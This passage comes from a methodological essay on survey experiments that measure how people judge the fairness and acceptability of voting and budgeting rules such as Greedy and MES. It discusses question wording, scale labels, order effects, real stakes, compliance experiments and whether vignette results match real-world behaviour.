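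A better test is whether something changes one rating but not the other. In the Swedish begging experiment, a referendum raised perceived fairness about five times as much as acceptance, which would be very unlikely if the two questions measured the same thing. Weil and Hänggli Fricker also analysed their eight questions separately and report that their findings did not change. That is a good reason to combine the answers when studying the same effects, but other changes to a vote may affect only some of the answers.

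It is also a long way from averaging eight answers to asking one question about everything. If each pair of answers has a correlation $r$, the reliability of an average of $k$ answers is

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.7$, the reliability is 0.95 for eight questions and 0.7 for one. Researchers who ask separate questions can combine the answers later, or compare them if they differ. A combined question leaves each respondent to decide which part matters, and the researchers can't tell which part each respondent chose.

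### Losers who answer separate questions

Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner (2023), in *How to be Gracious about Political Loss*, examined whether people accept defeat more readily when a leader on their own side does so graciously. Their online supplement, *How to be civil about political loss* (2020), gives the questions and the answers. In a Swedish survey, 481 people read that their municipality had gone against their wishes in deciding whether to ban begging, then answered four questions about the decision on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the supplement's section *S.I. 2 Pre-treatment measures and experimental vignette*.

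| What the losers rated | Average (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| The decision itself | 2.90 |
| How fair the way of deciding was | 3.86 |
| How just the procedure was | 3.84 |
| Willingness to accept and comply | 4.44 |

The losers disliked the decision, had mixed views of the procedure and were fairly willing to go along with the result. A person with these views might pick almost any number on the combined question from the COVID-19 experiment. The averages for "fair" and "just" are nearly identical, so asking about both probably adds little. The acceptance question is also flawed, because people who have no choice may comply with a decision they don't accept.

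A later Norwegian experiment in the same project shows that asking separate questions doesn't entirely separate the ideas. Nearly 1,400 people read that their municipal council had voted against their wishes on either a begging ban or higher tolls for diesel cars. In both cases, the council held a public debate and then voted. According to *S.I. 10 Effects on losers*, people who lost on the tolls rated this procedure 0.44 points less fair on a five-point scale than people who lost on the begging ban, so their ratings of the procedure also reflected the issue.

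Gracious messages did affect the answers differently. When a politician or newspaper on the losing side called the decision wrong but the contest fair, perceived fairness rose by 0.27 points compared with no message. The decision's perceived reasonableness rose by 0.15 and willingness to accept it by 0.18, but neither increase was statistically significant. This makes sense, because the message praised only the procedure. Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner had planned to use reasonableness as a second measure of fairness, but instead kept it as an additional check. That was sensible, because a decision can be reasonable even if the procedure was unfair.

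### Trust and trustworthiness

Questions about trust raise a further problem, because they can concern either what people think of someone or what they are willing to do. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Trustworthiness is a judgement about that party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence at the task, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

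The model also includes a person's general tendency to trust, so two residents who find a voting method equally trustworthy may not be equally willing to rely on it.

Mayer and colleagues had people and organisations in mind, and only some of the model fits a voting rule.

| | The rule | The people who choose and run it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Whether it reliably produces the kind of result it should, such as a proportional one | Whether they can run it without mistakes |
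| Benevolence | Does not apply, since a rule has no intentions | Whether they chose it for the residents' good |
| Integrity | Whether residents accept the principle behind it | Whether they count the real ballots and publish the real result |

A low trustworthiness rating for MES could therefore mean several things. An explanation or results from other cities might persuade a resident who doubts that the rule works. A resident who suspects that officials altered the votes needs published ballots and software, so that outsiders can repeat the count. A third resident may understand MES, trust the officials and still think the most popular projects should win. No explanation or recount will satisfy this resident, who objects to the rule itself.

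Weil and Hänggli Fricker asked separately about trust in the process and trust in the local council. The answers correlated at 0.85, so respondents seem to have judged the two together. However, the council was imaginary and had no record to judge. Residents of a real city may have strong views about their officials but none about how votes are counted.

*I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?* points out that it is also disputed whether people's ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity are distinct. But even if people rarely separate the three, a city needs to know which one is behind a bad rating, and it can't learn that from a single question about trustworthiness.

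### Judging a method by one result

The Zurich students had even less information. After they had rated the two lists for satisfaction and fairness, Yang and colleagues told them to suppose that aggregation methods A and B had produced the lists, and asked them to judge from "intuition" how trustworthy the two methods were. At this point the students knew only one result from each method.

People can learn little about a method from one result. In the ten-voter example, MES funds A and C, but an official who likes those two projects and ignores the ballots might fund them too. Someone who saw only the list would have to give both methods the same rating. The students' first trustworthiness ratings are therefore best read as another opinion of the lists, so it isn't surprising that MES scored higher on them, as it did on fairness.

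People may well judge real institutions in a similar way. *Understanding the psychological nature and mechanisms of political trust* applied the model of ability, benevolence and integrity to government, and found that people seem to use a government's performance to decide whether it is trustworthy. The study surveyed a convenience sample only once, so it can't establish which judgement came first. But residents can usually watch a government's performance for years, while the students saw a single list.

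Before the students rated the methods again, one group read how each method works. These students could now judge the method itself, so the question meant something different to them. Those who had seen charts of the results still didn't know how either method produced those results. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing respondents several results from each method, including some where the methods agree, or by explaining the methods before asking about them.

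### How the labels change the answers

The answer options changed as well. For the first trustworthiness rating they ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which doesn't fit a question that begins "how trustworthy". Agreement scales are often ambiguous even when they fit the question. In an example from James Madison University's *Assessment Toolkit*, someone who disagrees that single-religion schools offer better education might think they are worse or just no better. The second time, the Zurich options ran from "not at all trustworthy" to "very trustworthy", which is clearer but not comparable with the first set.

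The Norwegian experiment shows how much labels can matter, because it gave respondents one of two scales at random. One labelled all five points "not fair at all", "slightly fair", "somewhat fair", "fair" and "very fair". The other used the numbers 1 to 5, with words only at the ends. On the fairness question, 38 per cent of people chose the point at one end of the numbered scale, but only 14 per cent chose that end when every point had a label (*S.I. 9 Pre-treatment, vignette, post-treatment*, in the supplement). The share choosing the point beside it was 29 per cent with numbers and 58 per cent with labels.

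The supplement probably has the scale the wrong way round when it labels this end "not fair". Averages calculated from these counts are 0.20 points higher for the worded answers than for the numbered ones, whereas the supplement's own analysis has them 0.20 points lower. The same reversal appears for reasonableness and acceptance. If the labels are reversed, many losers who would give the procedure the top score on the numbered scale would call it "fair", but not "very fair", on the worded one.

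The labels changed the average fairness rating by 0.20 points, not much less than the 0.27 to 0.30 point change from the gracious messages. A city that labeled the answers with words one year and numbers the next could easily mistake the resulting difference for a change in public opinion.

Comparisons between groups that use the same answer labels are safer. A gracious message about democracy in general ("sometimes you win, sometimes you lose") raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points in *S.I. 11 Worded answer scale* and by 0.27 in *S.I. 12 Numbered answer scale*. A message that the contest had been fair raised them by an estimated 0.34 and 0.18 points, respectively. The difference between those two estimates could be due to chance, but only the 0.34 is statistically significant, so researchers who had used only the numbered scale might have reported that this message did not raise fairness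 ratings.

In Zurich, we can't tell whether the new labels added to the rise in trustworthiness ratings or reduced it, or by how much. Someone with a mildly good opinion of MES might choose the fourth of five points on an agreement scale, but only the middle point on a scale from "not at all" to "very". In that case, the new labels would have hidden part of a real increase.

Only the trustworthiness labels changed, so the fairness ratings can serve as a comparison. Among students who read how the methods work, MES gained 0.49 points for both fairness and trustworthiness, so the new labels may have made little difference to its trustworthiness rating. Greedy's trustworthiness rating rose substantially, but its fairness rating rose by only 0.05. Yang and colleagues conclude that understanding a method can make people trust it more without making it seem fairer.

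This is plausible, since someone can see exactly how Greedy works, believe it does what it claims and still dislike the result. The labels may explain some of the difference, because they may affect a middling rating differently from a high one. But they can't explain all of it, because students who saw the pie charts used the same new labels, and their trustworthiness ratings of Greedy fell slightly. Keeping the labels the same would have settled the question, as would giving each version to a random half of the students both times.

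### Order, contrast and guessing the aim

In the COVID-19 experiment, everyone started with majority voting, the most restrictive ballot, and moved on to more detailed ones. By the time they rated the formats, majority voting was the one they had used longest ago, and it compared badly with the later ones. People who had started with the modified Borda count might have found it laborious and welcomed choosing just one option. Four orders are enough for each of the four formats to appear once in every position and once directly after each of the others. Each order could have gone to 30 of the 120 participants.

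Students in Zurich also saw the formats in a fixed order, and Yang and colleagues found that the students did not rate the later ones as easier to use. This counts against a simple practice effect, but it doesn't rule out that a format looked better or worse because of the one before it.

The order of the questions can matter too. A student who has just called a list unfair may call the method untrustworthy to be consistent. Researchers can randomise the order, or ask some people only about fairness and others only about trustworthiness. The second approach prevents one answer from influencing the other, but researchers then can't calculate how closely people's two answers are correlated.

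Side-by-side lists can also exaggerate a difference. In the Zurich table, readers notice the rows where only one column has a tick and overlook the projects that both rules funded. Students may also have felt that they were expected to rate the lists differently. To measure this effect, researchers could show some people only the Greedy list, some only the MES list and some both. If MES leads by 0.6 points when people see both lists but by 0.2 when each person sees one, seeing the lists together accounts for 0.4 points of the lead. The 0.6-point lead is more relevant to how residents choose between rules, and the 0.2-point lead to how they will react when the results are announced.

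Finally, participants may guess what the researchers hope to find. People who have filled in four increasingly elaborate ballots can easily suspect that the study is about the benefits of elaborate ballots, and some will want to help by giving the answers they think the researchers hope for. Neutral wording reduces this risk, and so does showing each person only one version, because they then can't see what varies.

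To check whether guesses about the study's aim affect ratings, researchers can tell one randomly chosen group that they expect higher ratings for MES and another that they expect higher ratings for Greedy. If the two groups' ratings hardly differ, a vaguer suspicion about the aim is unlikely to have produced a large gap between the ratings of MES and Greedy. This is a stronger check than asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, because those who guessed correctly may differ from the rest in other ways.

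## Whether judgements of imagined decisions hold for real ones

Even clear questions are a problem if they ask about a decision that nobody has made. Respondents usually read about an imaginary municipality and gain or lose nothing from the result. They say whether they would accept it but never have to. Many are students, or people paid to answer online surveys, who will not live under the decision. A study that solves one of these problems can still have the others.

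### When people's own parties are at stake

Research on elections offers the best evidence on how a real stake affects people's preference for proportional results. Most of these studies keep respondents' own parties out of the question by asking whether seats should match votes, giving people an invented party to support, or showing actual results without the parties' names. In their 15-country survey, Blais and colleagues removed the names because they wanted principled answers instead of partisan ones. They note that when a country is considering electoral reform, people tend to prefer the system that would help their own party.

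During the 2019 Canadian federal election campaign, Blais and colleagues showed respondents possible results of the coming election, with the real parties' names. Each respondent's favourite party got the vote share that the polls predicted, six percentage points more, or six points less. The seats either roughly matched the votes or favoured the large parties, as forecasters expected under Canada's system. Each respondent saw four of the six combinations and rated how satisfied they would personally be with each, from 0 to 10.

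When the votes stayed the same and the seats became proportional, satisfaction rose by about a third of a point on average. The effect varied widely, as the averages in the appendix by Blais and colleagues show. The table gives the change in satisfaction.

| Party the respondent preferred | Party 6 points above the polls | Party level with the polls | Party 6 points below the polls |
|---|---|---|---|
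| Conservative | +0.44 | +1.33 | +0.75 |
| Liberal | −0.17 | −1.67 | +0.29 |
| New Democratic | +0.45 | +0.64 | +0.35 |
| Green | +0.71 | +0.71 | +0.70 |

The largest changes are in the middle column, where the Conservatives and Liberals each had 34 per cent of the vote. With disproportional seats, the Liberals had 49 per cent of the seats and the Conservatives had 42. With proportional seats, each had 36 per cent. Liberal supporters were much less satisfied when their party lost its lead, while Conservative supporters were much more satisfied, even though their party also had fewer seats.

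Supporters of the large parties reacted less when the same party led in both versions. A Liberal Party with 40 per cent of the vote got 57 per cent of the seats in one version and 42 per cent in the other, and its supporters were only 0.17 points less satisfied without the majority. Conservatives whose party had 40 per cent of the vote were slightly happier with 42 per cent of the seats than with 50. So the dislike of unearned seats seen with invented parties persisted with real ones, but it had little effect when proportional seats changed who was likely to govern.

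People who felt strongly about their party offer a further test because they had more at stake. Seeing their party get the most seats raised their satisfaction by about 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 for people with weaker preferences. After adjusting for whether their party came first, proportional seats raised satisfaction by about 0.6 points in both groups. A bigger stake seems to have made winning matter more without making proportionality matter less. However, this result depends on the statistical adjustment, and only supporters of the two large parties saw their own party come first.

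The stake in this experiment was still partly imagined, because respondents judged hypothetical results of a real election. People are not always good at predicting how they will feel. Respondents also had to say how satisfied they would "personally" be, which invites a partisan answer. If they had been asked which result was fairer, Liberal supporters might have minded less about losing their lead.

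A budget vote may resemble either case. For someone who cares about only one project, the choice of rule can decide whether they get what they most wanted, as it did for Liberal supporters in the middle column. But most supporters of Aarau's rejected bee project probably also backed a project that won, a consolation that losing voters seldom have in an election.

### Obeying a rule after a corrupt vote

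People can say they would accept a decision without giving anything up. Even the Swedish school classes that made real decisions about money reported their acceptance on a questionnaire. Research on compliance with the law often relies on surveys too, including Schnaudt's (2024) study of Germany, *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity and Election-Related (Non-)Compliance*. Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2022), in *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, instead observed whether people followed a rule when doing so meant giving something up.

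Groups of 100 people, recruited online, entered a lottery with a £100 prize. Half of each group, chosen at random, would get ten tickets each and the other half none. Before learning which half they were in, all participants decided whether they would give three tickets to someone with none if they got ten. Three tickets were worth 60p on average. With no rule in place, 61 per cent chose to give.

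Each group then voted on a code of conduct that would ask everyone either to give or not to give. Nobody would be punished for ignoring it. After voting, one group learned that the majority would decide. In a second group, only people who paid 20p would have their votes counted. People in the third were each offered 20p to switch sides, and in the fourth only the votes of people with household incomes above £40,000 counted. Participants then decided again whether to give, making one choice in case the code to give won and another in case the code not to give won. Apffelstaedt and Freundt later recruited a fifth group, for which a coin flip chose the code.

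| How the group chose its code | Followed "give" | Followed "don't give" |
|---|---|---|
| Fair majority vote | 85% | 70% |
| Voters had to pay | 75% | 60% |
| Voters could take money to switch | 73% | 68% |
| Only higher incomes counted | 76% | 76% |
| Coin flip | 75% | 70% |

Taken together, the three corrupt votes reduced compliance with the "give" code by 11 percentage points. A corrupt vote therefore had about as much influence on compliance as a coin flip. The published version (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2024) reports the same conclusion. But the coin-flip group took part more than a year after the others, so that comparison is less reliable than those between the four original groups.

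Neither corruption nor the coin flip, however, consistently affected whether people followed the "don't give" code, perhaps because doing so was also in their interest. Apffelstaedt and Freundt found that people followed this code largely when they expected others to, and the corrupt votes did not change those expectations.

This experiment also measures losers' consent by what people did. After a fair vote, 56 per cent of the people who had voted against the "give" code followed it anyway. Corruption lowered that figure by an estimated 9 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Among people who had voted for the code, compliance clearly fell, from 96 to about 85 per cent. Winners evidently cared how they had won, which counts against the theory that fair procedures matter mainly to losers, at least when the procedure is this bad.

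Compliance fell most among people whose own votes had not counted and among those who thought the corruption had distorted the result. These two factors account for roughly 80 per cent of the differences between the fair and corrupt votes. But people chose whether to pay or take the money, so those who lost their votes may have been less cooperative to begin with.

### What compliance leaves out

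The main advantage of observing compliance is that participants can't raise it just by being polite to the researchers. They have to give something up in private, with no reward for obeying. But compliance doesn't show why a person complied. Most people gave before there was any code, so many who "complied" may have done what they wanted to do anyway. Apffelstaedt and Freundt could allow for this because they had recorded what each person did without a code, and a city usually can't record that.

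Participants also chose what they would do under each code without knowing which had won, so nobody had to decide whether to obey just after learning that they had lost. A resident whose favourite project has just lost is in a more emotional position.

A budget vote poses a more basic difficulty because it rarely requires residents to obey anything. The city builds the playground whether or not they accept the decision. The relevant behaviour would be lodging an objection, demanding a recount, voting against the council, or staying away from next year's vote. Each of these is ambiguous. For example, someone who stays away may have lost faith in the process or may be happy to let others decide.

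Behaviour and ratings are most informative when researchers collect both from the same people. Apffelstaedt and Freundt partly did this with a questionnaire at least two weeks later, presented as an unrelated survey. The offer of money to switch sides reduced compliance by 22 points among people who said that taking a bribe is never justifiable, and by 1 point among everyone else. What people said about corruption was related to what they had done, but this was the most striking of many comparisons, so the true difference is probably smaller. A similar study could ask people to rate the fairness of the vote and then check whether those who gave low ratings kept their tickets.

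### Survey answers and real referendums

Another test compares imagined decisions with real ones that closely resemble them. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet that briefly described each applicant, then voted by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes to check survey experiments that gave the same seven kinds of facts about invented applicants, including their sex, country of origin and education.

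In the real referendums, origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had rejection rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than otherwise similar Dutch applicants. In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities and randomly assigned each to one of five survey designs. Four designs presented applicants one at a time or in pairs, described in a paragraph (a vignette) or a table (a conjoint). The fifth required respondents to choose one applicant from each pair. A separate group of university students and staff in Zurich also completed this forced-choice version.

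The table compares the effects of the applicants' characteristics in each survey with their effects in the referendums. The correlations are between the rejection rates predicted for the real applicants from the survey results and those predicted from the referendum results.

| Design | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error | Correlation | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
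| Table, pairs | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Paragraph, pairs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not possible |
| Paragraph, one at a time | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Table, one at a time | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Table, forced choice (students and staff) | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | not possible |

A table with two applicants side by side came closest to the real votes, and it reproduced the disadvantage of Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The average errors make the other designs look better than they were, because most of the 21 effects were near zero and therefore easy to match. Single paragraphs were off by only 4 points on average, but they missed the effect of origin, which was the most important finding from the real votes.

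This is surprising, since the single paragraph looked most like the leaflets. Hainmueller and colleagues think that respondents paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. Fewer of them then accepted everyone, which is an easy way to finish a survey quickly. If a share $s$ of respondents accepts everyone without reading, the measured effect of any characteristic shrinks to

$$(1-s) \times \text{the effect among attentive respondents}.$$

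Some people surely accepted everyone on principle, and real voters may have been inattentive too. But the pattern suggests that the many acceptance studies that show each respondent one short vignette may underestimate the effects of both procedures and outcomes.

The result also gives some support to showing people two budget lists side by side, as the Zurich experiment did. Side-by-side comparison may exaggerate differences, while inattention hides them. The Swiss match could mean that these errors roughly cancelled out, but they may not do so for budgets.

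### Why a good match on votes may not extend to fairness

All the designs did badly at predicting what share of applicants voters would reject. The best design predicted 21 per cent, while the real figure was 37 per cent. An experiment can therefore correctly identify what makes a decision more or less acceptable but still give the wrong overall level of acceptance. That error matters more to a mayor who wants to know whether most residents will accept the result than to a researcher comparing Greedy with MES.

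The referendums also tested a different kind of answer from a fairness rating. Respondents said whether they would accept an applicant, and the real votes showed whether people like them had done so. Official records offer no similar way to check fairness ratings. The closest check would be to ask people who had just lived through the same decision to rate it, but their ratings would also be survey answers.

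The referendums also did not directly decide anything for the people who voted in them. The applicants won or lost, and neither the survey nor the ballots recorded what they thought of the procedure. A city that wants to know whether the losers of a budget vote consider it fair can learn little from a study that predicts how people vote on others' applications.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge very similar applicants in a survey, and 480 did so. Applicants with Turkish names were 7 percentage points less likely to get a real invitation than those with German names, but the names made no difference in the survey.

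The survey also failed on a less sensitive characteristic, so employers hiding discrimination that they knew was wrong may not fully explain the mismatch. Applicants who had dropped out of university did slightly, but not significantly, better than other school leavers in reality, and 5 points worse in the survey. The match was no closer among employers who took more time over their answers or showed less tendency to present themselves favourably. It also didn't improve when Forster and Neugebauer looked only at employers who had taken part in both stages, so a difference in who answered can't explain the failure.

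Möller and Petzold's *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* reviews 16 validation studies to try to explain such conflicting results. It finds that vignettes often identify what influences behaviour when acting demands little or social norms are weak, even if they overstate how often people act. Where norms are strong and acting demands a lot, as in hiring, vignettes tend to get both the influences and the frequency wrong. The Swiss referendums fit this account reasonably well, since a secret vote demands almost nothing of the voter, even though norms against discrimination are strong.

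It is harder to tell whether stated acceptance of a budget vote is too high or too low. The answers may overstate how much residents accept the result, because many people feel that a good citizen should accept a democratic decision. But they may understate how many will stay quiet, because protesting takes time and people who say they would not accept a result may do nothing about it.

Experiments can also draw attention to things people would otherwise overlook. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) argues that when people weigh several features at once, an experiment can inflate the features' effects, change their order of importance or even reverse their direction. The Zurich pie charts may have had this effect, because on results day most residents would probably look first for the projects they voted for, not for each district's share of the money.

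### Who answers the questions

In the Swiss study, the students' and staff's answers matched the referendums least well. Fourteen of the 21 effects estimated from their answers differed significantly from those in the referendums, compared with six for citizens who used the same design. The students and staff showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, and surveying only them would have led the researchers to the wrong conclusion about how the municipalities voted.

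The students who rated Greedy and MES also came from universities in Zurich. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it makes groups of students comparable with each other and not with other residents. If students make up a share $w$ of a city's voters, the average preference for MES in the whole city is

$$w E_{\text{students}} + (1-w)E_{\text{others}}.$$

The students rated MES 0.62 points fairer than Greedy before any explanation. If they were a tenth of the voters and everyone else rated MES only 0.1 points fairer, the citywide difference would be about 0.15.

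Young, educated people in a large city may differ from others more in their attitudes to immigrants than in their ideas about sharing a budget. Ambuehl and Bernheim's Swiss students favoured compromise about as often as members of the public in Sweden and the United States. In the 15-country election survey, Blais and colleagues found that education did not change what made people rate a result highly. Using a student sample is therefore less worrying when a study tests a general principle than when it measures reactions to particular projects, where age, income and having children are bound to matter.

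Online samples are usually more varied, but they consist of people who chose to answer surveys. In the lottery experiment, participants were 31 years old on average, and about a third came from non-Western countries. Corrupt votes tended to reduce compliance more among people who considered their own country relatively democratic. The average fall in compliance of 11 points therefore depends partly on who signed up, and the fall might be larger in a city with a long history of clean elections.

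Even a perfect sample of voters would leave out residents who never vote, though they also pay for the budget and live with the results. If they don't vote because they think the process is unfair, surveying only voters will make it look fairer than residents as a whole think it is.

### Losing once and losing every year

Imagined decisions also happen only once, whereas residents may live under the same rule for decades. Suppose that two cities each leave 40 per cent of voters with nothing every year. In one, the losers are always the same people, like voters 7 to 10 under Greedy. In the other, who loses is a matter of chance each year. After five years, 40 per cent of voters in the first city have lost every time. In the second, the figure is

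$$0.4^5 \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1 per cent. A survey that describes a single year's vote would give both cities the same rating, although the voters in the first city have much more reason to complain. This is a serious omission in research on proportional rules, whose main purpose is to protect groups that would otherwise keep losing.

Researchers could randomly vary whether the description says that the losing group also lost the previous four votes. That would show whether people consider repeated losses less fair. It would not reproduce the resentment of someone who has lost five times, or the indifference of someone who stopped paying attention after the second loss. Laboratory groups that vote repeatedly with real money at stake would come closer, especially if some members were always in the minority.

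### What random assignment protects

The strongest argument for using imagined decisions is that they allow comparisons no city would permit. A council can't ignore poor residents' votes to see whether those residents become less cooperative, or choose at random who will lose. Real decisions are also hard to learn from. Even the Swiss referendums were useful only because researchers knew almost everything voters had been told about the applicants, which is rare.

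Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a change in the description caused a change in the answers, among the people who took part. This can be enough to reject a sweeping claim. For instance, the invented-party experiment counts against the claim that ratings reflect only self-interest, whatever happens in a real election. Vignettes also suit research on which principles people hold. Despite their results, Forster and Neugebauer recommend that researchers continue to use vignettes to study normative judgements, as the method was developed to do.

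Random assignment doesn't justify a forecast of how many residents will accept a result, or a claim that winning matters twice as much as procedure outside the experiment. Both depend on the stakes, the available information and the people involved, and random assignment doesn't make any of these realistic.

To measure part of the gap, a city could ask residents before a budget vote how fair they would consider the result if their favourite project lost, and then ask those whose project did lose how fair they consider it. If this second group had predicted an average of 3.5 out of 5 and then gave 2.8, they would have overestimated their rating by 0.7 points. Aarau's before-and-after surveys came close to this, but the first described an invented vote instead of asking residents to imagine their own favourite project losing.
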